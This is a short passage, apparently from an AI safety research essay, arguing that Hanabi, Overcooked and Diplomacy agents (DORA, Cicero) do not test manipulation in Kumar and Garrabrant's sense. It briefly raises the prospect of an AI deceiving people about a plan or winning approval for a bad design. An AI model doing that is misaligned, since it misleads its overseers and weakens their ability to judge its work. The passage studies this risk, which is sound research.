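These games do not test manipulation in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. In Hanabi and Overcooked, an agent that misled its partner would usually lower its own reward. Diplomacy players gain from deceiving each other, but DORA played a version without messages. Cicero exchanged messages with people, but it had learned from human games and text, and no version was trained without them for comparison. Estimating how fast a cook works also requires far less knowledge of people than deceiving someone about a plan or winning their approval for a bad design.
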